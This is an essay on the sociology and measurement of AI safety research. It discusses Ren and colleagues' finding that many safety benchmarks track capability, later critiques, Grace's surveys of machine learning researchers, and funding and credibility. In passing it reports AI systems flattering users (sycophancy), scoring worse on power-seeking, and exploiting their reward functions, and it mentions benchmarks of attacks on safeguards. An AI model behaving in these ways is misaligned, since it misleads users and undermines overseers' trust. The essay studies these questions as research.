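Ren and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation of 81.2 percent between models' general capability and their scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Someone who knew only how capable the models were could have put them in nearly the right order for truthfulness. For comparison, five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test have a correlation of 0.8.

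For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, are meant to measure much the same ability, and their scores have a correlation of 81.5 percent. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5 percent with one another, so TruthfulQA tracked general capability more closely than a typical pair of capability tests tracked each other. TruthfulQA scores also had a correlation of 83.1 percent with the amount of computing used in training.

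The 81.2 percent correlation between truthfulness and capability might be much lower among models of similar ability. The models tested ranged from very small ones to some of the best open models of the time, and almost any test that requires reading comprehension will rank models in roughly the same order across such a range. The correlation also does not show that 81.2 percent of a model's truthfulness comes from capability, or that no training method could make a model more truthful without making it more capable.

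#### Results

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising models on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
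| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get around safeguards | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power score) | Avoiding power-seeking in text adventures | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

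The choice of metric could matter as much as the subject being measured. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence. Calibration had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, because that score also rewards accuracy. The correlation was 20.1 percent with a metric that isolates calibration.

#### Criticism and boundary-work in one paper

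The correlations do well on the working test, partly because designers of safety benchmarks can act on them by reporting a benchmark's correlation with capability and looking for a better measure if it is high. Ren and colleagues also applied the same standard to research on bias, which belongs mostly to AI ethics, and to work from their own circle. ETHICS, one of the benchmarks that did worst by that standard, came from a team that included Hendrycks and Basart.

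Ren and colleagues wrote that the decision about what counts as safety research is often "sociological rather than scientific", because readers tend to accept anything by a safety team or a famous safety researcher. This is an example of what Latour and Woolgar called credibility. Ren and colleagues also mentioned, "for sociological context", that scalable oversight was popular among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but not with most AI researchers, which has no bearing on whether the method works.

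The paper criticizes alignment theory most strongly, meaning the practice of reasoning from possible catastrophes back to research problems. Ren and colleagues called it "counterproductive" as a guide for machine learning research and wanted to replace it with measurement. They listed arguments for and against each area under the heading "dubious", including Stuart Russell's argument that a machine with an incomplete objective may push whatever the objective leaves out to extremes.

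Their data do not support such a broad conclusion. A high correlation with capability shows that a benchmark fails to isolate the problem a theorist had in mind, and Ren and colleagues acknowledged that current tests would miss the rare failures alignment theorists worry about most. Some results even favor the theorists. Greater capability did not solve every problem, since more capable models flattered users more and scored worse on power-seeking. The paper is more persuasive on its narrower point that researchers could not tell by argument alone which benchmarks would measure capability.

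#### Later responses

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains why capability and safety cannot be fully separated. Safety tests measure a model's potential to cause harm, so GPT-5 may rightly score worse than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. A correlation with capability, positive or negative, can therefore be part of what a test is meant to detect. Ren and colleagues had already accepted this for tests of dangerous knowledge, but it is difficult to decide which other tests should be treated the same way.

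In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the question to AI agents by running four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of these, R-Judge, models label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of unsafe records a model catches and the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7 percent of the time. This gives it an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. The link with capability again depended on the metric. Models' scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with how well they sorted both kinds of record, but only 0.16 with how often they recognized a safe one.

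Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between recognizing safe behavior and refusing harmful tasks, which seemed to show a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, and their largest correlations are far too strong to be accidents of this kind, but the same caution applies to their moderate ones.

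*Frontier Lag* (2026) applies the method outside safety research. It follows *Safetywashing* most closely, auditing what academic papers claim about AI capabilities, and asks authors to report exactly which version of a model they tested and how they prompted it. Ren and colleagues had earlier made a similar demand of safety researchers.

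## Whether credibility-seeking explains the field's rise

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers wanted to reassure the public about loss of control. By 2026 California required developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The credibility cycle is one explanation. Safety researchers produced results that other people could use, and the recognition brought them money, staff and access, which they used to produce more results. If that is right, researchers' standing should rise in steps, each time they publish work that some audience knows how to judge. The gains should go to the people who published the work, not to everyone who gave the same warning.

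Other explanations for the field's rise are simpler. AI may have become capable enough to make the worry plausible. Eminent scientists may have endorsed the field, or donors may have funded its rise. The safety researchers may also have been right, and other people eventually noticed. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and machine learning researchers, ministers and donors may have changed their minds for different reasons. Machine learning researchers' opinions are the easiest to check, because Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led surveys that asked them nearly the same questions several times.

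### Three surveys of machine learning researchers

Opinion before 2016 is hard to measure. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (reposted in 2025), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013, including people from a philosophy conference who mostly did no technical work. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts.

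Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, chose a more clearly defined population. In 2016 they contacted researchers who had published at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the survey with researchers who had published at the same two conferences and closed on August 3, about four months before ChatGPT came out. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a third round from October 2023, which covered six conferences and journals and offered each participant $50.

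| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Think Stuart Russell's argument points at an important problem | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

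The question about priority defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's potential risks, and its examples included interpretability and policy research, so someone could want more of it without fearing extinction. The question about Russell quoted his argument about machines with incomplete objectives, which is closer to the safety community's main concern. For that question, the table counts people who chose the top two of five answers. The share who thought the problem he described was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI also rose, from 8 percent in 2016 to 27 percent in 2022.

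Most of the movement therefore came between 2016 and 2022, and the median estimate of the danger did not change. Researchers seem to have become more willing to see the subject as worth studying without becoming more pessimistic. Some of the change may come from newcomers who held different views from the start, since the two conferences had roughly five times as many authors by the second survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey of 296 researchers from 2019, but the wording had changed too much to compare its results with those from 2016 and 2022.

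The usual objection to surveys of AI researchers is their low response rates. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were not worried about AI had ignored the invitation. Another commenter doubted that the effect could be very large. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, a survey that found 40 percent were worried would imply a true share of just under 20 percent. But the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, which gave worried people little reason to answer so much more often. Prominent researchers were underrepresented. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

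In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defense of the survey's method, Grace reports that only 10.3 percent of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, excluding them would lower the share who did from 70 percent to about 67, which limits how much safety researchers could have distorted the results.

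The probabilities are less reliable than the trend. In another 2023 survey, college graduates put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent when they answered in percentages. When they answered as one chance in some number, after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025). The answers also depend on who is asked. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers put a slightly altered version of Grace's extinction question to people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard, and the median answer was around 50 percent.

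Grace also wrote that she had run another round in 2024 and that the results were coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which appeared in November, asked 241 language models the extinction question and still used the 2023 answers as the human comparison. The three rounds in the table end too early to show whether the 2025 experiments changed anyone's mind.

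### Capability, endorsement, money and truth

If growing capability explains the field's rise, concern should grow after machines do something new, and everyone who gave the same warning should benefit. The public and official response fits the first prediction well, since reporters and governments took up the subject within months of ChatGPT's release. Researchers' answers fit it less well. Between 2016 and 2022, their forecast for human-level AI moved by one year, while support for safety research rose by 20 points. Over the following year, the forecast moved 13 years closer and support rose by one point. Researchers may still have been reacting to new capabilities, since a model can seem worth controlling long before it can do every job.

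Advances in AI capability are less helpful in explaining who gained influence. MIRI had been warning about advanced AI for years before ChatGPT, but governments and companies turned mostly to people with a record of experiments, such as Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. The credibility account predicts this, because experiments gave machine learning researchers something they could judge and use. The preference also has a technical explanation, since MIRI's proofs had little to do with the neural networks that companies built.

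Researchers did not become markedly more supportive or concerned in the months after Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement in May 2023, as they should have if eminent supporters explained the field's rise. Between the second and third surveys, support for safety research and the median estimate of extinction hardly changed, and the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. Russell is also eminent, but far fewer people accepted the argument in 2016, when the questionnaire attached his name to it. Officials may have responded differently. They chose Bengio to chair the international report, which suggests that a famous name mattered more to people who could not judge the research themselves. Credibility was still at work here, but it came from Bengio's research on neural networks, not from safety research.

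If donors' money explains a field's rise, the field's standing should improve some time after the money arrives and decline after it goes. The Future Fund is the best natural test. It opened too late to have much effect on the answers researchers gave in the summer of 2022, and public attention rose sharply just after it collapsed. Steady giving is harder to rule out as a cause, because Open Philanthropy's grants grew over the same years as researchers' support. Without donors, there might have been few safety researchers for a government to hire in 2023. Money was therefore probably necessary for the field's rise, but MIRI's long dependence on donors suggests that money alone did not persuade other scientists.

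The remaining possibility is that safety researchers succeeded because their results were right. If so, researchers should gain standing after their claims pass tests, even if they are outsiders. The emergent misalignment result fits this well, since few people expected it and other teams soon reproduced it. The explanation works less well for the earlier period. Researchers read the same argument from Russell in 2016 and 2022, so its soundness did not change. By 2022 they may have seen better evidence for its premises, such as trained agents that exploited their reward functions. The field's largest claim, that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, has not been tested in a way that could have earned the field its standing.

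A result can be correct without being believed. It still has to reach people who can check it or act on it, and the credibility cycle describes how that happens. If false results that pleased funders did as well as true ones, credibility-seeking could explain the field's rise but the correctness of its results could not.

### What would count against the cycle

An analyst using the credibility cycle can describe almost anything as a conversion of one resource into another. If a researcher resigns from an AI company and warns the public, the analyst can say she is converting inside knowledge into recognition. If she stays, the analyst can say she is protecting her access. Karin Knorr-Cetina and Richard Whitley complained that the model left too much out, but it also has the opposite fault of fitting almost any outcome. Treating access as a seventh resource makes this worse, because an analyst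 who can add a resource whenever a case does not fit can make the model fit any case.

To explain anything, the model has to rule out some patterns in advance. The clearest such pattern would be strong results that repeatedly bring researchers neither money nor access. A study could compare safety papers whose main findings other teams had reproduced with papers whose findings other teams had tried and failed to reproduce, all by researchers who started with similar reputations. If the first group did no better in grants, hiring or access over the next three years, the link between results and resources would look weak. The study would need grant records and companies' access agreements, and the agreements are often private. A single success such as METR's cannot replace such a study, because METR came to attention partly because it succeeded.

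Evidence that funders kept paying for research their own reviewers thought poor would also count against the model. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI comes close to being an example. A defender could answer that the grant was partly for MIRI's earlier work in describing the problem, which is a reasonable answer for one grant but would be much less convincing for ten years of them.

Christiano's center tested GPT-4 before it had published the work that made METR famous. His earlier research may have earned that access, but he also knew people at OpenAI from having worked there. If companies mostly give access to former colleagues, regardless of what those colleagues have published, then personal ties explain more than the credibility cycle does. Comparing evaluators with similar publications but different connections would help separate the two explanations.

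### A second laboratory at the Salk Institute

The model also came from a study of one laboratory, but its users have often treated it as a description of science in general. Havstad (2020), in *Forty Years after Laboratory Life*, thought that only a replication could justify this generalization. She spent about two years observing a gene expression laboratory at the Salk Institute, more than three decades after Latour's visit, and interviewed its members 21 times. She chose not to study the same laboratory as Latour. Its head, Roger Guillemin, won a Nobel Prize two months after Latour finished, and she wanted a group that was still competing for that kind of recognition.

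The scientists in the second laboratory were still concerned with credit. In the first hour of an interview, the head of the laboratory mentioned the Nobel Prize fourteen times. One paper in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell* was often enough to get a junior researcher a laboratory of their own. The scientists also objected to Latour and Woolgar's most disputed idea, that scientists construct facts instead of discovering them, as strongly as Guillemin's staff had. Havstad counts this objection as part of the replication, because the same ideas fitted well, and the same ones badly, in both laboratories.

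The laboratory's funding resembles that of AI safety. Most of its budget came from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a philanthropy that had chosen the laboratory's head in 1985 and paid every year without a new application. Past recognition could secure money for decades, with few of the repeated grant decisions that the credibility cycle emphasizes.

Havstad's replication makes it less likely that Guillemin's group was an exception, but it tests the model in a similar setting. Both laboratories were prestigious, worked on related parts of biology and belonged to the same institute. The Dutch studies by Hessels and colleagues cover a wider range, though also among successful groups. None of these studies covers a field that publishes on forums and depends on companies for access to what it studies. Havstad also used Latour and Woolgar's own concepts, so she could find out whether they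 fitted, but she did not test whether another account would have fitted better.

### Where a claim comes from and whether it is true

A person commits the genetic fallacy by judging a claim true or false by its origin, as someone would by dismissing *Laboratory Life* because of who funded it. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar 1979) reports that a special grant from the Salk Institute, where the study took place, helped pay for Latour's fieldwork. The institute's founder, Jonas Salk, wrote the introduction, in which he doubted some of the argument and hoped that others would criticize it. Nobody could learn from the list of funders whether scientists behave as the book describes, and Havstad found out more by going to see how they behave.

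In AI safety, too, a researcher may study deception because a donor pays for it, but her motive doesn't change whether the model in her experiment deceives people. Anyone with access to the same model and method can check the result.

The origins of a claim matter when a listener has to take someone's word for it. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, for example, had to weigh METR's honesty and its dependence on the company. An expert's personal estimate of extinction risk also requires trust in the source. Asking about motives in such cases is an ordinary way to judge a witness. The answer can lower a reader's confidence in the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

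A sociological account is more useful for finding questions that nobody has asked. Grace's surveys are an example. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy supported the 2016 round, and the FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 round but went bankrupt before it could pay. Both rounds asked about outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a question about eleven other scenarios. Of those asked, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent thought the same of worsening economic inequality. These answers measure concern rather than probability, and they do not make the extinction estimates wrong. But the first two rounds provided little information about what else worried the researchers.

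Grace denies that funders influenced the results. She writes that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to participants to reduce bias. This is a good reply to the charge that funding slanted the results, but it says less about the choice of topics, because funders can shape a survey just by supporting people who already share their interests.

Safety researchers have noticed similar gaps themselves. Some of the 17 experts McLean interviewed thought their community had relied too much on theory, shown too little independent thought and long ignored policy as a route to safety. All of them took existential risk at least fairly seriously, so they had little to gain by discrediting the field. Critics who list neglected subjects still have to argue that each one deserves attention, since researchers leave many questions alone for good reasons.

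### The critics' own interests

Critics of AI safety also need money, readers and influence. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun both worked for AI companies when they dismissed the risk. Ethics researchers who want officials to consult experts on social harms are asking for a role that people like them would fill. Pointing out these interests doesn't refute the critics' arguments, just as pointing out a safety researcher's donor doesn't refute that researcher's arguments.

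Nathan Matias, who studies technology policy and works with affected communities, writes that when experts disagree about AI, they are also competing for funding and power. He makes this claim in *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a review of Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name about Cold War scientists. He includes himself, saying that when he and other scientists independent of the industry call for independent evaluation, they are also making a financial argument, based on the economics of preventing corruption. He wants governments, universities, nonprofits and auditing firms to offer stable jobs in testing AI, as they already do for medicines and cars.

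Matias finds reasons in Wilson's history to distrust insiders. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became models of the independent nuclear scientist after they criticized a weapons system in *Scientific American*. Wilson says their draft supported the weapon until the magazine's editors intervened, and that both men had contracts with weapons makers. Matias also cites another reviewer's point that governments depend heavily on experts' forecasts when a weapon is hardly ever used. He wonders whether prominent people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to build something like the military-industrial complex, with its job security.

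Officials have to rely on forecasts of AI's dangers because they cannot wait for a catastrophe to measure them, and this is a real problem. But the nuclear comparison also weakens the suspicion that experts' warnings are financially motivated. Nuclear weapons could destroy cities whether or not the physicists who warned about them were paid, and a government that had dismissed the danger because of their contracts would have made a terrible mistake.

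Each side also tends to attribute disagreement to ignorance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least worried, and attributes much of this to a gap in "safety literacy". Reading about the risks may make people worry, but the link could also arise because worried people are more likely to read about them. In the 2023 survey, 55 percent of the researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Both explanations protect the standing of the experts who offer them, and both could be tested by teaching people the missing material and seeing whether they change their minds.

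Evaluators in the stable jobs that Matias wants would still benefit from a general belief that AI needs evaluating. But someone whose salary does not depend on the company, or on a donor with a strong view of the answer, has less to lose by reporting that a particular model is safe or unsafe.
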